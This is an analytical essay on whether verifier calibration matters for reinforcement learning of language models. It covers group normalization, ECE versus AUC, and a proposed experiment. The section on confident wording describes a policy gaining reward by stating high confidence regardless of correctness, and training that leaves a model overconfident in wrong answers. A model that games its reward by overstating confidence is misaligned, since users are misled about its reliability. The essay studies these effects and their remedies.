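Worse discrimination, even without worse calibration, could explain the collapse. The poorly calibrated verifier had a twentieth of SWE-RM's training data, and Shum and colleagues say its AUC was also lower. A and B had equal amounts of data but differed in everything else. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, which is large given that AUC varied by only about 0.02 to 0.03 for each policy in the comparison of five success-to-failure ratios. On eight randomly chosen tasks, A gave successful attempts high scores and failed ones low scores, while B's scores for the two overlapped.

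### Does a calibrated score give the right update?

Shum and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the *policy gradient*, each update moves the policy's weights in the direction

average of s · g

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a candidate, meaning the direction in which the weights must move to make that candidate more likely. With true outcome labels y, the direction would be the average of y · g. They claim that the two averages are equal if the scores are calibrated.

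A policy learns nothing from calibrated scores if they are all the same. Suppose it solves a task half the time and the verifier scores every candidate 0.5. The scores are calibrated, but the average update is 0.5 times the average of g, the gradient of a candidate's log-probability. That average is always zero because the probabilities of all candidates add up to 1.

For a policy with one adjustable number, the gap between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, g is 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. The true labels give an update of

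0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25

while the constant score gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0

Training on Scorer X would also produce no learning, despite its ECE of 0, because it gives all candidates for a task the same score. Scorer Y has an ECE of 0.425, but it scores correct candidates 0.05 higher than wrong ones, so its update would point in exactly the right direction and be 5% of the right size.

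Calibration makes the error y − s average zero among candidates with the same score, but those candidates have different gradients, so the two updates can still differ. They are equal only if the average of (y − s) · g is zero. Since g averages zero on each task, it is enough for the error to be uncorrelated with g within each task. In the constant example, the error is 0.5 where g is 0.5 and −0.5 where g is −0.5, so the two are perfectly correlated. Calibration also isn't necessary for the updates to be equal. A verifier that scored failures 10 and successes 11 would have an error of −10 on every candidate, so its expected update would be correct.

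Shum and colleagues also claim that miscalibration always increases the variance of the update. Halving every score of a calibrated verifier is again a counterexample, because it makes the verifier miscalibrated but halves every term s · g, which cuts the variance to a quarter. Their formula splits the update into a calibrated part and an error part, but the inequality leaves out the covariance between them. In this example, if the calibrated part has variance 1, the error part has variance 0.25 and the covariance is −0.5, so the total variance is 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25.

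Halving the scores lowers the variance of the updates but also halves the average update. The signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, so the lower variance isn't an advantage. A developer could get the same effect by halving the step size.

### What group normalization cancels

The SWE-RM experiments didn't use the plain policy gradient. They used GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which, like the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each candidate with the others for the same task:

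advantage = (score − mean score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores in the group

The update uses the advantage in place of s. Multiplying every score in a group by a positive number a and adding b changes the mean to a × mean + b and the standard deviation to a × standard deviation. Both a and b then cancel, so every advantage stays the same, even if a and b differ from task to task.

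This cancellation is a problem for researchers who want some tasks to count for more. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents to answer questions about photographs and multiply each group's advantages by its own weight. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would remove that weight, so they divide by a single number for the whole batch. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also finds that GRPO cancels task-dependent scaling of pass/fail rewards. It adds that the division generally makes the expected update differ from the policy gradient of the original objective, so a proof about the plain policy gradient doesn't automatically extend to GRPO or GSPO.

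For a verifier, the cancellation means that ECE can count errors that have no effect on training. Suppose a calibrated verifier gives three candidates for a task scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and these scores are equally common on the dev set. The table shows what happens when a developer transforms all the scores without changing their order:

| Transformation | New scores | ECE | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
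| None | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Halve and add 0.5 | 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Cube the odds | 0.999, 0.50, 0.001 | 0.07 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Divide the odds by 4 | 0.69, 0.20, 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.37, −0.38, −0.99 |

The transformation with the highest ECE has no effect on training. Cubing the odds has no effect here either, though only because these three scores are symmetric around 0.5. But dividing the odds by 4 moves the middle score closer to the lowest one, so training makes the middle candidate less likely instead of leaving its probability unchanged. Verifier B may have had this kind of error, because its 1:4 training data would tend to make its odds too low. We don't know how much of B's ECE came from this kind of error and how much came from errors that cancel.

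If the scores in a group take only two values, no order-preserving transformation changes the advantages. Scorer Y's scores on the easy task, four of 0.95 and one of 0.90, give advantages of 0.5 for the correct candidates and −2 for the wrong one. The true labels give the same advantages.

Pooled AUC has a similar problem. Shum and colleagues argue that each wrongly ordered pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but most pairs in their AUC span two different tasks, and GSPO never compares across tasks. Within-task AUC would be the relevant measure.

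Normalization enlarges tiny differences. If four wrong candidates score 0.011, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.009, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as large as if the scores reflected a real difference in quality. *SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same AI grader to score the same groups of answers twice. Because all the answers in a group share a mean and standard deviation, a change in one score shifted the advantages of the whole group. The two scorings could produce updates that pointed in partly opposite directions.

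### Adding the score to another reward

The scale of the scores matters again when a developer adds them to another reward, as Shum and colleagues did. Suppose three attempts finish, one passes the tests with a score of 0.3, and two fail with scores of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Reward | Passes, s = 0.3 | Fails, s = 0.9 | Fails, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Tests plus s | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
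| Tests plus s/2 | 1.32 | −0.22 | −1.10 |

With the full score, training makes the failed attempt with a score of 0.9 more likely. That is useful if the tests wrongly rejected a good patch and harmful if the verifier is wrong. Halving the scores makes the attempt's advantage negative, so training makes it less likely. If the verifier's scores were the whole reward, halving them would have no effect. A constant added to all three scores still cancels out.

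Giving the score a small weight doesn't limit the risk in groups where every attempt has the same test result. The scores are then the only differences, and normalization scales them to the same size whatever their weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses such a case, in which agents received a small extra reward at every step. The training software normalized up to 200 steps from four attempts together, and some advantages reached 5 to 9 in magnitude, compared with a maximum of about 1.7 when normalizing four whole attempts.

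The combined reward may not need probabilities. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, had a coding agent compare pairs of its own attempts at the same task when both had the same test result. They turned these preferences into a small bonus that never raises a failing attempt's reward above a passing one's. Agents built on two sizes of Qwen3 improved on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live. Since the bonus came only from comparisons, at least some of the benefit of finer rewards is available without a calibrated verifier.

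### Two judges built on one language model

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) is the closest test so far of calibration in training. It compares two judges, one of which was built by the company Agnihotri and Kapoor work for. Both judges use the same 27-billion-parameter language model and the same prompt. One takes the probability of each verdict from the model's next-token predictions. The other, the company's "decision model", has an extra output layer trained to make decisions. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a Platt map for each judge on 1,024 answers by other models, then used the scores to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. They checked all 25,600 training answers in each run against an answer key, so they could measure calibration as the policy changed.

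| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | ECE during training | AUC during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Next-token judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.943 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.956 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The decision model had half the ECE of the next-token judge, and using it as the reward was associated with a gain of 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). Each reward was used in only one run. The difference may not come from calibration, because the decision model also ranked answers better. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the next-token judge.

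Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation. Rescaling the scores therefore affects training, but adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't. The next-token judge's average score was 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true success rate. Any part of that shortfall that was the same for all answers to a problem had no effect on training, though it counted towards the ECE.

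A further experiment used only problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. On these, the decision model became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. The reward also gave partial credit for correct steps, and the average reward was 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. The trained policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, a difference that could be chance. The small gap in reward between right and wrong answers, 0.32 instead of 1, is a more direct problem than the overconfidence that Agnihotri and Kapoor blame for the shortfall. If the decision model had overrated every answer to a problem by the same amount, subtracting the mean would have removed the error.

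### Rewarding confident wording

Some errors remain after any kind of normalization because they change which candidate scores higher. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one such error in how reward models treat an answer's stated confidence. They took answer pairs from RewardBench and added a line to each answer stating a confidence on a scale of 0 to 10, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

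Without the added confidence line, the reward model ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. That fell to 41% when the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence. Leng and colleagues then compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in stated confidence. ArmoRM scored the confident copy higher for 97% of the good answers and 87% of the bad ones. A policy trained on such scores can raise its reward by stating high confidence, whether or not its answer is right.

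They tried two remedies. *PPO-M* trains the reward model further on answers with added confidence lines, using the loss

−log sigmoid(r(good, high) − r(good, low)) − log sigmoid(r(bad, low) − r(bad, high))

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. One reward model preferred the high-confidence copy for 94% of bad answers before the change and 38% after. Its accuracy on the original pairs hardly changed.

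*PPO-C* leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and compares this score r with a running average m of recent scores. With the stated confidence c rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is

r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5)

If m = 1.0, an answer with r = 1.5 gets 1.9 when the policy states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.1 when it states 0.1. For an answer with r = 0.5, a stated confidence of 0.9 gives 0.1 and a stated confidence of 0.1 gives 0.9.

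The formula simplifies to m + 2c(r − m), which is linear in c, so the policy does best by claiming full confidence when it expects an above-average score and zero confidence otherwise, even if its real chance of being right is 60%. A proper scoring rule would reward it for stating 60%. The formula also uses one running average, m, across many prompts, although a Bradley–Terry model's scores can have a different arbitrary constant on each prompt. If all answers to a prompt score above m, the policy gets more reward for sounding certain about even the worst of them.

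Averaging the published results for Llama3-8B over six question sets, with the model reasoning step by step, gives:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 0.348 | 0.570 |
| Ordinary PPO | 64.4% | 0.298 | 0.579 |
| PPO-M | 66.1% | 0.256 | 0.573 |
| PPO-C | 65.8% | 0.208 | 0.575 |

Both remedies lowered ECE without lowering accuracy, and scores on two tests of open-ended conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the average AUC didn't improve, so the policies became less overconfident overall while their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The same idea worked better in one test with direct preference optimization, where the AUC of Mistral-7B's stated confidence on GSM8K rose from 0.525 to 0.718. Ordinary training on the same extra data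 gave an AUC of 0.595.

A flawless reward wouldn't make a policy's confidence accurate either, because a reward that depends only on correctness doesn't reward a policy for expressing doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident even in its wrong answers.

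### What uncertainty estimates add

A calibrated probability of 0.5 can mean that annotators are evenly split or that the reward model was trained on too little similar data to predict which response they prefer. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to measure the uncertainty that comes from limited data. One is to train several small output layers, or heads, on the same language model and use the standard deviation of their scores as the measure.

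Suppose three heads score one candidate 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a second candidate 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Both average 0.8, but the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.26. If the training reward is the average minus one standard deviation, the candidates get 0.70 and 0.54. An order-preserving map of the average score would leave them tied. Uncertainty estimates can therefore change how candidates rank within a task, and group normalization doesn't cancel that change.

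Bradley–Terry training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so one head might score them 2.1 and 0.7 while another scores them 7.1 and 5.7. Both heads give the same preference, with the same margin, but the standard deviation of each answer's score across the two heads is 3.5. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps each head's scores centred near zero.

Each reward model in the comparison also gives a range for every preference probability. If two answers score 1.4 apart and each score has a margin of 0.5 either way, the probability is 0.80 and the range runs from sigmoid(0.4) = 0.60 to sigmoid(2.4) = 0.92. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' score ranges don't overlap. The *RewardUQ* ranking gives reward models credit for confident predictions that are right and penalizes them for confident predictions that are wrong.

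No method in the comparison was best in every case. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method, and methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already learned to score answers. The comparison deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates produce better policies. Some of the work it reviews uses these estimates during training to penalize or filter out uncertain scores.

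### An experiment that would isolate calibration

A developer could isolate the effect of calibration by training policies on one frozen verifier and changing only the scale of its scores. Each version would apply a single strictly increasing map to the scores on all tasks, so AUC and best-of-N success would be identical at the start. Razin and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they squeezed ArmoRM's scores, which slowed training without changing the order of the answers. But ArmoRM's scores aren't probabilities of success, so the test provides little evidence about calibration.

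Four versions would cover the main possibilities:

| Scores used for training | Calibrated at the start? | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Platt-scaled scores | Yes | The baseline |
| Baseline scores, halved, plus 0.5 | No | Should match the baseline under GRPO, despite a high ECE |
| Baseline odds divided by 4 | No | Whether uneven spacing within a task does harm |
| Baseline odds multiplied by 4 | No | Whether the opposite distortion does the same |

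A fifth version would add random noise to the verifier's scores and then recalibrate them. It would have a low ECE but a lower within-task AUC. If it trained a worse policy than the versions with distorted odds, discrimination would matter more than calibration for errors of those sizes.

The developer should repeat the experiment with the scores added to test results, where halving the scores is no longer harmless. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, halving the scores also halves the update, so the developer should also run the halved scores with twice the step size.

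Maths problems would suit the experiment because an answer key can label every candidate. Even the baseline scores may lose their calibration as the policy changes, so the developer should measure ECE and within-task AUC on the policy's new answers throughout training. Each version would also need several runs. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about four runs per version, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine, before allowing for the limited number of test problems.
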